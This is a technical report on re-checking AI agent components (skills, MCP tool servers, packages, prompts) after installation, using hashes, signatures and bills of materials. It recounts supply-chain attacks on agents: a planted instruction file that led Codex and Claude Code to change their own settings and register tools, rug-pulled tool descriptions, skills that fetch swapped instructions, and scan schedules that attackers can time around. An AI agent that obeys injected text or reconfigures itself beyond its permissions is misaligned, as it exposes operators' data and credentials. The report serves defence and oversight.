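# Runtime verification of software components in AI agents: re-checking signatures, hashes and software bills of materials after installation

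## What an agent is made of, and what signatures, hashes and bills of materials say about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or querying a database, and other software carries them out. Much of that software comes from people the operator doesn't know. Runtime verification means checking repeatedly, while the agent runs, that its components are still the ones the operator approved and that the approval is still justified. A component is any part that shapes what the agent does: a software package, a container image, a tool server, a prompt, a configuration setting or the model itself.

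Software teams have long checked the components they install by comparing a hash, verifying a signature or reading a bill of materials. They usually do this once, at installation or approval. Any later difference from the approved state is drift, whether an attacker or a routine update caused it.

### An example agent

One example of an AI agent is a coding agent that a software company runs on its own server. Developers assign bug reports to the agent, which reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and proposes a change for a person to review. Seven kinds of component determine how the agent behaves.

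| Component | What it does | Who can change it | Can the company inspect its bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | Bundles the operating-system files, the language runtime and the agent program | The company's build system; the publisher of the base image underneath; anyone who can write to the image registry | Yes |
| About 40 packages | Supply ready-made functions such as web requests and text parsing | Each package's maintainers, through new releases; whoever edits the company's version list | Yes |
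| Two skills | Explain how to write release notes (the company's own) and how to migrate a database (from a public repository) | Their authors; anyone who can write to the folders, possibly including the agent | Yes |
| Local tool server | Searches the code, as a process inside the container | Its publisher, through new releases; anyone who can write to the container's files | Yes |
| Remote tool server | Reads and updates the bug tracker, on the tracker company's machines | The tracker company, at any moment | No, only the tool definitions and results it sends |
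| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | Anyone who can write to the configuration service that stores it | Yes |
| Hosted model | Reads the task and picks the actions, on the model provider's machines | The provider | No, only the model's name and its output |

Even a component that can be inspected can change unnoticed if nobody checks it. Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* describes a health-data agent, Biotrackr, that fetches its system prompt from a cloud configuration service. Someone who edited the prompt directly in that service would bypass the release process. The agent would load the new text at its next restart, and the code history would not record the change.

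### How the agent gets tools and skills

Both tool servers in the example use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open protocol through which agents discover and call external tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, sets out the exchange. First the client, which is the part of the agent program that handles the protocol, sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a tool definition for each tool it offers. The bug tracker's server might send this one:

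```json
{
  "name": "close_issue",
  "description": "Close an issue and leave a comment.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "issue": { "type": "integer" },
      "comment": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["issue"]
  }
}
```

The client passes the name, description and input schema to the model, which uses them to decide when to call the tool and what to send it. An outside company's description therefore ends up among the model's instructions. The specification also lists optional fields, such as a display title and an output schema, but none for a version number, hash or signature of the definition.

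The next step is approval. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show which tools the model can reach and ask for confirmation. It lets the application decide how to design this step. A developer might read the definition of `close_issue` carefully or approve it without reading it.

When the model selects a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns a result. The request does not include a fingerprint of the definition that the developer approved, so a call to `close_issue` looks the same even if the tracker company has since rewritten the tool's description or the code behind it.

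Servers may change their tool lists at any time. A server that supports change notices should alert clients that have subscribed to them, and a client can then request the list again. Under the revision of July 28, 2026, clients may also keep a copy of the list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, release candidate announcement, 2026). The specification's example allows five minutes. The list also no longer varies between connections, although it may still depend on the caller's permissions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). This matters for checking because two copies of the coding agent with the same permissions should now receive the same tools, unless the server has changed its list in between.

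A skill needs no server. It is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain an ability. The example agent's database skill looks like this:

```
migrate-database/
├── SKILL.md             name, description and instructions
├── scripts/
│   └── migrate.py       code the agent runs
├── references/
│   └── naming-rules.md  text the agent reads when it needs it
└── assets/
    └── template.sql     file the agent copies into its output
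```

Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the published format, requires only `SKILL.md`. According to GitHub's guide to skills for its Copilot assistant, the agent reads a reference file when something points to it and uses a script when executing it, while assets never enter the model's context. A reviewer who opens only `SKILL.md` has therefore not seen everything the agent may later read or run, and a hash of that file won't detect edits to the others.

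In Agent Skills, the version number is optional text in the file's opening block, and an author can change a script without updating the number. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes a draft convention that would give users a more reliable identifier, because publishers who follow it post an index of their skills with a SHA-256 hash for each.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

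A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, the most common kind, turns an input of almost any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

The company computes h₀ = SHA-256(d₀) from the approved data d₀ and stores h₀ as the reference value. Later it computes SHA-256(d) from the data d it finds and compares the result with h₀. If the two hashes match, d and d₀ are identical for all practical purposes. Pinning a component means refusing any data whose hash does not match h₀.

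Pinning by version number or label is weaker, because it relies on somebody else to keep the same bytes under the same name. The publisher of a container image can move a tag such as `10.0` to a newer image. A digest is a hash of the image's manifest, which lists the hashes of the image's contents. A DZone article on securing the software supply chain of AI agents recommends converting every tag to a digest before a container starts. Velida describes Biotrackr's base images as pinned, but the pins are tags, so a later build could start from different bytes.

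The company can't tell from a matching hash who made a file or whether it was safe when the hash was recorded. If the database skill was already malicious then, its hash will keep matching. A mismatch doesn't show why the file changed, since a security fix and a backdoor both change the hash.

A signature ties data to whoever endorsed it. The publisher of the local tool server holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. For a release d, it computes a signature s = Sign(private key, SHA-256(d)), and anyone can then run Verify(public key, SHA-256(d), s). The check succeeds only if s was made with the private key and d has not changed since. The company then knows that the holder of the key endorsed these bytes, but not whether the holder was careful or a thief had the key. It also doesn't know whether this is the release it approved, because versions 1 and 2 both carry valid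 signatures from the same publisher. A malicious update signed by the real publisher therefore passes the signature check but fails the comparison with the pinned hash.

A provenance record is a signed account of how, where and from what source someone built a component. The record for the example agent's image would identify the source repository, the branch, the build workflow and the hash of the finished image. DZone describes a gate that checks such records before a container starts. The gate compares the signer's identity, the source repository, the workflow file and the branch with the company's policy, and rejects the container if any of them differs. This would stop an image that an intruder built on a laptop and pushed to the registry with a stolen password, but not malicious code that a reviewer had mistakenly merged into the main branch, because the company's own build system would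 produce that image and issue an accurate record for it.

A running component's lineage is the chain of provenance records that links it back to its build, its source and its earlier versions.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats. An entry for one of the agent's packages might look like this in CycloneDX, with invented values and a shortened hash:

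```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "http-helper",
  "version": "2.4.1",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/http-helper@2.4.1",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5b1c…" }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "MIT" } }]
}
```

The `purl` field is a package address, here pointing to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. When someone reports a flaw in version 2.4.1, the company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains that version. But an SBOM's accuracy depends on when and how it was made. Tools can produce one at any of six stages, from design to the running system, and an SBOM made at the build stage will omit a package that the agent installs the next day.

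Tool servers fit this format less easily. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that a third-party MCP server is more than an installed package, because its tool names, descriptions and schemas directly affect what the agent plans and does. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes extra fields for such servers. An entry for the local code-search server could read:

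```json
{
  "name": "code-search-mcp",
  "version": "0.9.3",
  "permissions": ["read:/workspace"],
  "sha256": "e07a…",
  "last_audit": "2026-10-14",
  "manifest_sig": "…"
}
```

Chu's hash may cover either the server's program or its manifest, the file that describes the server. The company can hash the local server's program, but for the bug tracker's server it can hash only what the server sends, which leaves the code behind the tools unchecked.

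The proposal belongs to a wider effort to extend SBOMs to AI systems. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists models, datasets, prompts and tools. Chu's version requires a hash of the system prompt when the agent loads it. For skills, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes an inventory in CycloneDX format that records each skill's content hash, permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities.

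Researchers have not agreed on how much one document should hold. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) favours separate records, with the SBOM covering packages, the AIBOM covering models and their training, and a third record covering the agent's permissions. *AgentFlow* (2026) would also record connections, such as which agent can call which tool and which tool can reach which data. For the coding agent, the record would then show that a bug-tracker server exists and that the model can close issues.

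Models are the hardest entries to verify. If the company ran a model from its own disk, it could record a hash of the file, and *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) provides for this in its schema. With a hosted model, the company has no file to hash. Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of its service, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to a key. The company could check that certificate, but it would still have to trust the provider about which model is behind the name.

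Even for models that anyone can download, an AIBOM may consist largely of what the publisher chose to disclose. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a generator from the security organisation OWASP to produce AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The generator collects each model's public description, licence, configuration details and other metadata and arranges them in the CycloneDX format, so an error in the publisher's description can pass straight into the AIBOM. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) argues more broadly that most AIBOM proposals so far concentrate on declaring components and do little to connect the declaration with what the system actually runs.

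### The OWASP recommendation

The best-known call to repeat these checks comes from the same organisation, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. On December 9, 2025, OWASP (2025) released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, a list of the most critical security risks facing AI agents, developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The fourth entry, ASI04, covers agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. In the article that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario connect this entry with components that agents pick up while running and that attackers can poison.

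One of the ASI04 controls, which Velida quotes one by one, is to "Re-check signatures, hashes, and SBOMs (incl. AIBOMs) at runtime". The same control calls for monitoring of behaviour, privilege use and lineage. An early public draft of *ASI04* was more explicit about timing, calling for checks "throughout runtime, not only at install time". Other controls in the entry provide the signatures and hashes that a later check needs. They ask operators to sign prompts and tool definitions, and to pin prompts, tools and configurations by content hash. Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's chair, likewise warns in the slide presentation *Agentic Security* against treating assurance as "one and done".

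The instruction sets no interval between checks and does not explain how to re-check a component whose bytes the operator cannot obtain. For the coding agent, those components are the remote server's code and the hosted model. Practice can also fall well short of the instruction. Velida lists request tracing, a log of tool calls and a weekly scan for vulnerable or outdated dependencies under this control, and calls the result partial. All three are useful, but none of them recomputes a hash or verifies a signature on the running agent.

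## Why a check at installation does not last

When the coding agent's installer checks a hash, a match shows that the bytes are the approved ones at that moment. The agent may use those bytes an hour or six months later. Security researchers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use, often shortened to TOCTOU.

### Time of check and time of use

A program may check a condition and then act as if it still holds, even though the condition has changed. For example, a program might confirm that a user may edit a file, and an attacker might then swap in a different file before the program writes to it. This problem is older than AI agents, and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) credits Bishop and Dilger (1996) with defining it.

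A check at installation shows that the SHA-256 hash of a component's data matched the reference value at that time. It gives no information about changes made between the check and the moment the agent runs the component. If the company repeats the check every T hours, an altered file can run for at most T hours before the next check, and for T/2 hours on average if alterations happen at random times. With a weekly check, the maximum is seven days. These figures assume that the check covers the altered data and that nobody restores the original before the next check.

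Agents also have much shorter gaps within a single task. Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 office tasks, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting, and judged that in 56 of them something could change between one tool call and the next. In their tests with the messaging app Slack, the average gap between two calls was 1.7 seconds. Combining the calls into one operation cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

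There is still little research on this problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only two papers on it. Both concern data that an agent reads during a task, such as a calendar or a web page. Far more time passes between approving a component and running it, and at least five kinds of change can happen in that time.

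### Changes to installed files

Suppose the company approves the `migrate-database` skill in September and records a hash of the whole folder. In November someone with access to the server edits `scripts/migrate.py`. The agent runs the edited script the next time it gets a database task. The installation log has no record of the edit because nobody installed anything.

An intruder or a colleague fixing a bug could edit a skill's files after installation. The agent itself could also edit them if it has permission to write to its own skill folder. Configuration files, including the list of tool servers that the agent may contact, can be changed in the same way.

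*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, recounts a real attempt to make an agent change its own setup, which the company Forever Security described in October 2026. A text file that looked like ordinary engineering guidance appeared in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to alter its machine-wide settings, register a new tool server and install a package. Forever's product blocked the package before installation.

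Forever's researchers then reproduced the attack in an isolated environment, where Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which changed its settings in about half of the tests. Both rates come only from Forever, which sells protection against such attacks.

A successful attack of this kind on the example agent would leave it with three tool servers instead of the approved two. A check that covered only the approved two would not detect the third.

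### Updates and floating versions

A floating version is an instruction to install whatever is newest within some range. If the local tool server came from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, the company's version list could contain either of these lines:

```
"code-search-mcp": "^0.9.3"    accepts 0.9.3 or any later 0.9.x release
"code-search-mcp": "0.9.3"     accepts only release 0.9.3
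```

With the first line, the next rebuild of the container could install version 0.9.4, which nobody at the company has read, instead of the approved version 0.9.3.

The best-known case of a harmful update to a tool server is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI assistants send email. It copied the name and code of a genuine server made by the email service Postmark, which says it had nothing to do with the package. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the backdoor, 15 versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to September 17, 2025.

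A user who inspected any of the first 15 versions would have found a working email tool. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15. If that date is right, the package turned malicious within two days.

The size of the damage is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and, assuming that a fifth of them were in active use, guessed that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day through the package. Paubox, an email company, puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm. The developer deleted it after Koi made contact, but Koi points out that the copies already on users' machines kept working.

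Skills can change under a fixed name in the same way. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, which the security company published in August 2026, reconstructs a campaign that began with honest copies of other people's skills. The attacker cloned the public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name. Zenity's timeline, which draws on the repository's history and on archived web pages, runs as follows:

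| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 5 | The cloned skills appear on skills.sh, a public skill registry. Their files are unchanged copies of the originals. |
| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository. The skill files remain clean. |
| July 11 | The attacker adds a malicious setup document in seven places. The skills reach the registry's trending list the same day. |
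| August 2 | The registry's owner, Vercel, and GitHub remove the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. |

A review of the skill files on July 5 would have correctly found them harmless. A hash of the full folder taken that day would not have matched a copy downloaded on July 12. The harmful command was in a secondary document, not in `SKILL.md`, and the agent opened that document only when it needed to install or start the tool.

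The skills remained available for three weeks after the change. The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, and other researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. By August 2, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for the skill family. Zenity stresses that this is not the number of people affected, because the counters add up several skills that refer to one another, and it does not know how many users the attack harmed. As with postmark-mcp, removing the skills from the registry did not clean the machines that already had copies, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

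A more recent case involved automatic updates. On October 29, 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the code gathered information about the machine and tried to open a remote-login tunnel.

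Users could not identify the tampered version by its publisher's name. According to the anoni.net article, it appeared under Anthropic's verified account on the marketplace, and Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor published. As of November 2, neither company had explained how this happened.

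Anthropic released a clean version, 2.1.314, several hours after the tampered one appeared. A machine with automatic updates could therefore have moved from a good version to a bad one and back within a day. A weekly check of the extension would have found only the clean release. The attacker's login key could still have been on the machine, because updating the extension did not remove it.

### Changes on a remote server

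The tracker company can change the bug tracker's server without altering anything the coding agent's operator has installed. Suppose a developer approves `close_issue` on Monday, when its description reads "Close an issue and leave a comment." On Wednesday the tracker company, perhaps only to get better bug reports, adds an instruction to the description to include the latest test log in the comment. The model reads the new description and starts sending logs, some of which may contain passwords.

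If the change is malicious and comes after the user has approved the component, it is called a rug pull. The postmark-mcp update was also a rug pull, but in that case the user at least received a new file. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists rug pulls among the threats that arise because MCP requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of its content's integrity. A client instead relies on the server's address or location on disk.

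MCP also does not require the client to ask the user for approval again when a tool definition changes. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight kinds of malicious tool server and found that the protocol did not force the user to renew the approval in any of the eight cases. Only one case directly tested later changes, with the server replacing an approved definition with a different one. The result was the same with three separate server libraries.

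Rashidi used a reference client, not a commercial product, so the finding concerns what MCP requires. An application may add its own check, but that check would have to handle the many definitions that change for ordinary reasons.

The tracker company can also change the code behind the definition without changing the definition itself. The coding agent's operator cannot hash that code. If `close_issue` began forwarding each comment to an advertising firm, every check of the definition would still pass.

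### Content fetched while running

A skill can lead the agent to do something new even if the skill's files never change. Suppose `references/naming-rules.md` in the database skill tells the agent to read the current naming rules at a web address. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the skill's files d and the fetched page e. The company's reference value is SHA-256(d), so it stays the same when e changes.

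The security company AIR demonstrated this in an experiment published on June 22, 2026. It wrote a skill called `brand-landingpage` for building a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill directed the agent to get setup instructions from an outside web address that AIR controlled.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the address at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. During this period, several automated scanners marked the skill's files safe, and the maintainers of a popular skill collection accepted the skill after a few days. AIR also advertised it on Instagram. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page contained instructions for agents to download and run a script that only sent the user's email address to AIR.

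AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The company's later report, *Plugin4Shell*, repeats the number and says AIR took control of those agents. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either claim, and AIR was preparing to sell a managed skill marketplace when it published the experiment.

Other parts of the account are easier to check. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the public evidence on GitHub, including the submission, its review and the file itself. The skill was still available there on September 23, three months after AIR's report, and its text contained no malicious lines. The Hacker News also considers the method sound but doubts the scale.

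Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, points out that the owner of the link could rewrite the page at any time after the scan. Repeating the scan every hour would not have helped, because the scanned files had not changed. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation already warns that skills that fetch outside content are risky for this reason. Such skills appear to be common. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR, by its own count, found more than 17,800 public add-ons that take instructions from unverified outside sources, with 6.7 million installations between them.

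### New information about an unchanged component

Sometimes the reason for trusting a component disappears even though neither the component nor anything it fetches has changed. This happens when researchers disclose a flaw in the component or its publisher revokes the key that signed it.

Flaws can go unnoticed for years. On July 1, 2024, the security company Qualys disclosed a serious flaw in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to other computers. It affected versions going back to March 2021. If the coding agent's container image had included one of those versions, the image's hash would have been the same on June 30 and July 2, but the company running the agent would have needed to reconsider whether to keep using the image.

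Software written for agents has had similar flaws. Shen and colleagues cite one in mcp-remote, a client package for connecting to remote tool servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine, and they report that it affected hundreds of thousands of developers' environments. Even users who had correctly verified the package at installation were exposed.

Deliberate backdoors also become public knowledge only after a delay. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, identifies postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16 onward. The entry is dated September 26, nine days after that version was released. Someone who searched the database when installing that version on September 17 would not have found this entry, and would have had to search again on or after September 26 to see the warning, even though the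 installed bytes had not changed.

A signing key can also become unsafe after installation. Suppose a thief copies the private key of the local tool server's publisher, and the publisher revokes the key. The old signature still passes, because Verify(public key, SHA-256(d), s) depends only on its three inputs, and none of them has changed. The company learns of the revocation only if its software checks for it. A publisher or marketplace may have to replace keys at short notice, as Cursor did after the October attack.

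### What agents add to an old problem

Ordinary software faces all five kinds of change too. A web server, for example, can download a bad update or contain an undiscovered flaw. The consequences are harder to contain in agents, partly because ordinary text can steer them. Shen and colleagues explain that anyone who can edit a tool's description can influence the agent without altering any code. Security checks that look only for changed code will miss an edited sentence in a prompt, a tool definition or a skill's reference file.

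Agents also choose components in the middle of a task. A conventional program follows paths that its developers wrote in advance, so they can list the libraries it will load. Lilienthal and Hong note that older defences against TOCTOU depend on such fixed paths, whereas an agent makes a new plan for each request. The coding agent might work for weeks without the database skill, then load it to handle an unusual bug report. It might also decide to install another package, in which case no approved version exists to compare against.

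The agent's access makes a bad component more damaging. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, a malicious skill can act through the agent's identity and the accounts the agent is logged in to. The coding agent can read the source code, change bug reports and perhaps use cloud credentials, so an altered skill could do the same. The skills Zenity investigated searched for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

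Often nobody is watching when the change takes effect. Koi observes that an assistant may call an email tool hundreds of times without anyone reviewing the messages. A person sending them by hand might have noticed an unfamiliar address in the copy field, but the assistant received a report that the email was sent and continued with its task.

### Whether immutable images and version locks are enough

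Many engineers would say that if a company uses immutable images and strict version locks, nothing can change after approval, so there is no need to check again. An immutable image is a container image that nobody edits after its release. The company runs it with a read-only file system and replaces the whole image to make a change. A strict version lock lists the exact version and hash of every package allowed in the image.

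The argument is largely right about altered files and unwanted updates. It fails for the other three kinds of change.

| Later change | Do an immutable image and strict locks prevent it? | What remains exposed on the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Installed files | Yes, for files inside the read-only image | Writable skill folders, and the system prompt in its separate configuration service |
| Updates and floating versions | Yes, if the installer compares hashes | Skills or packages that the agent adds during a task |
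| Remote server | No | The bug tracker's definitions and the code behind them |
| Fetched content | No, unless the company also blocks the outside address or stores an approved copy | Any page that a skill tells the agent to read |
| New information | No | Every component with an undisclosed flaw or a key that may later be revoked |

Locking a component's version can prolong exposure to a newly disclosed flaw, because the flawed release stays in place until somebody approves a replacement, whereas a floating version might pick up the repair at the next rebuild. Even a company with strict locks therefore needs a way to learn about new flaws and act on them.

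The coding agent also can't work in an entirely read-only container, since it has to edit code and run tests. The company can limit it to one writable workspace and keep skills and settings outside it. This removes many opportunities to alter components, but the agent can no longer install a missing package for itself.

Even where locks should work, the software that enforces them can fail. In September 2026, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, did not confirm that the plugin code they installed was the version the marketplace had pinned. AIR sells a competing safeguard, so its claim that millions of agents were affected deserves caution. But a company could look for the flaw on its own machines by hashing the installed files and comparing the result with the reference value.

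## Re-checking the files on the machine

A company can repeat a hash check on any component whose bytes it can obtain. For the coding agent, that includes everything except the remote tool server and the hosted model. The check is simple to run, but it is harder to decide how often to run it and how to stop an intruder or the agent from altering the reference hashes along with the files.

### Hashing a whole folder

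A skill is a folder, so its reference value has to cover every file inside. The company can produce one as follows:

1. List every file in the folder and its subfolders, sorted by path.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file.
3. Write each hash and path on its own line, and hash the resulting text. The result is the tree hash.
4. Store the list and the tree hash as the reference values.
5. Later, repeat steps 1 to 3 and compare the results with the stored ones.

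If file i has path pᵢ and data dᵢ, its hash is hᵢ = SHA-256(dᵢ), and the tree hash of n files is H = SHA-256(h₁ p₁ h₂ p₂ … hₙ pₙ). On Linux, one command run inside the folder performs the first three steps:

```
find . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum | sha256sum
```

Suppose someone edits one line of `SKILL.md` in the database skill. It used to tell the agent to try the migration on the test database first, and it now tells the agent to use the live database. With invented and shortened values, the comparison would look like this:

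| File | Approved hash | Present hash |
|---|---|---|
| `SKILL.md` | 7c1e… | d940… |
| `assets/template.sql` | 19b3… | 19b3… |
| `references/naming-rules.md` | c65a… | c65a… |
| `scripts/migrate.py` | 8f02… | 8f02… |
| Tree hash of the folder | a2f8… | 5e07… |

The company can see from the tree hash that something in the folder has changed, and from the list that the change is in `SKILL.md`. To find the edited line, it also needs a copy of the approved file, because nobody can recover text from a hash.

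The tree hash also depends on the file paths. If someone swapped the contents of two approved files, the tree hash would change, even though each file's hash would still be on the approved list.

Small choices in the first step can let changes go undetected. The command above skips symbolic links (entries that point to a file elsewhere), so someone could add a link to a password file without changing H. It also ignores permissions. The scan should start from the parent folder so that it finds new skills as well as changed ones. A scanner that saves time by skipping files with an unchanged size and date is easy to evade, because anyone who can edit a file can usually reset its date.

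### How often to scan

The simplest arrangement is a scan every T hours. The mean delay of T/2 given earlier comes from averaging D = T − U, where U is the time from the last scan to the change and every value between 0 and T is equally likely:

E[D] = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − u) du = T/2.

The table below estimates how much a coding agent can do in that time, assuming it works without a break and makes one tool call every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour. The rate is illustrative, and some agents are faster. With the 1.7-second gaps that Lilienthal and Hong measured in Slack, the figures would be about six times as high.

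| Time between scans | Mean delay | Tool calls in the mean delay | Most tool calls before a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 15 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 180 | 360 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 4,320 | 8,640 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 30,240 | 60,480 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 129,600 | 259,200 |

These delays end when the scan runs. If the scan only sends an alert, the agent keeps working until somebody reads it.

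Periodic scans can miss a change that somebody reverses before the next scan. If scans run every T hours and an altered file stays in place for L hours, where L is less than T, a randomly timed scan has an L/T chance of finding it. The tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours. Even if a machine had kept it the whole time, a daily scan would have had a 46% chance of catching it, and a weekly scan about 7%.

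An attacker who knows the scan schedule can evade detection by altering a file just after one scan and restoring it just before the next. Random scan times prevent this. If scans follow a Poisson process with an average interval of T, the time since the last scan doesn't help predict the next, so no moment is safer for the attacker than any other. However, the mean delay before the next scan is T, instead of T/2 with fixed intervals.

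Official rules allow long intervals between checks. SI-7 is the integrity control in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. It requires organisations to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and to define how they will respond. Its first enhancement, described in myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Integrity Checks*, lets an organisation check at startup, at chosen events, at a chosen frequency, or some combination of these. Suitable events include the installation of new software and the discovery of a new threat. For cloud services at the US Defense Department's impact levels, myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* gives a frequency of at least monthly. At the rate assumed above, the coding agent would make about 130,000 tool calls during the mean delay before a monthly scan detects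 a change.

The catalogue also has an enhancement, SI-7(12), that requires checking user-installed software before it runs. According to FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, no baseline in the US government's cloud approval programme includes this enhancement. The strictest baseline does include SI-7(15), which requires cryptographic authentication before installation.

### Checking a component when the agent loads it

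The agent program can also check a skill each time it loads one. It recomputes the tree hash, compares it with the reference value and passes the instructions to the model only if the two match, so an edit made weeks earlier never reaches the model. A typical skill folder is small enough to check in a fraction of a second.

The program should read each file into memory once, hash those bytes and pass on the same bytes, because the file could change between the check and a second read.

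A check at loading can't detect later changes to a component that the agent loads only once. The local tool server might run from September until December without a restart. A scheduled scan would detect a change to its files in October, so the two methods complement each other.

### Workloft's test of a daily scan

There is little published evidence on how such scans perform for agents. One small first-hand account, *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), comes from Workloft, which runs AI agents that hold credentials for deploying software. It describes a Python script that computes one tree hash for each of 60 units on the company's main agent machine. The units include skills, Claude Code plugins and a local MCP server with its Python packages. Previously, no unit had a hash covering all its contents.

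The script runs inside a security scan at 04:00 each day and takes about 6 seconds. If it finds a difference, it sends a message naming the added, removed or modified files, but it never blocks the agent. It checks each symbolic link by its target, which avoids the gap in the command above.

Alfred and Bob then tested the script on ten cases, and it gave the right result in all of them. Seven imitated attacks, including one extra line in a skill's instructions, a script that used a git token to push code, a file replaced by a link to a secrets file, and an edit that kept the file's size and faked its date. The other three were a deleted skill, a harmless new skill and an unchanged folder. Workloft's existing scan of configuration files missed the planted changes because it checks only files such as `CLAUDE.md`.

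The people who built the script also chose the ten cases, and a hash comparison gives the same answer every time, so the ten successes can't be treated as random trials and used to estimate a success rate. The test mainly shows that the script reads the right files and doesn't rely on dates. It could not show how many alerts ordinary updates cause, because Workloft published the result on December 5, 2026, right after pinning the units. None of the ten cases involved tampering with the script or its stored hashes.

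A scan takes six seconds, so Workloft could run one every five minutes and keep the scanner busy only 2% of the time. This would cut the mean delay in detecting a change from 12 hours to two and a half minutes. Hashing time therefore does not limit a machine of this kind to one scan a day. Reading the alerts takes longer. The script also scans for warning signs, but these are noisy by themselves, and 9 of the 60 approved units would trigger one if they arrived as new. Alfred and Bob use these signs only to annotate changes that hashing has already detected.

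### Checking each block as the machine reads it

Hashing a large file before each use is slow. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model could take a minute or more, even if the agent needed only part of it at first. With a Merkle tree, the computer can check one small block without reading the rest of the file.

The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page explains how Linux computes a root hash for a single file. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into a new block. The kernel then hashes the new blocks and repeats the process until one block is left, whose hash is the root hash.

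For a file of 1 GiB, the numbers are:

| Level | Blocks | What each block holds |
|---|---|---|
| File | 262,144 | Data |
| 1 | 2,048 | 128 hashes of data blocks |
| 2 | 16 | 128 hashes of level 1 blocks |
| 3 | 1 | 16 hashes of level 2 blocks |

To check one data block, the kernel hashes that block and one block on each of the three levels above it, then compares the last hash with the root. It hashes 16 KiB instead of 1 GiB. If a single bit of the data has changed, the hashes no longer match and the read fails. The tree increases the storage a large file needs by about 1/127.

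Fs-verity makes the file's contents permanently read-only. A program can then ask for the file's digest, which is a hash of the root of the file's hash tree together with details such as the file's size. Getting the digest is equally fast for files of any size. The kernel checks data whenever it reads it from disk, but not when it reuses a verified copy still in memory.

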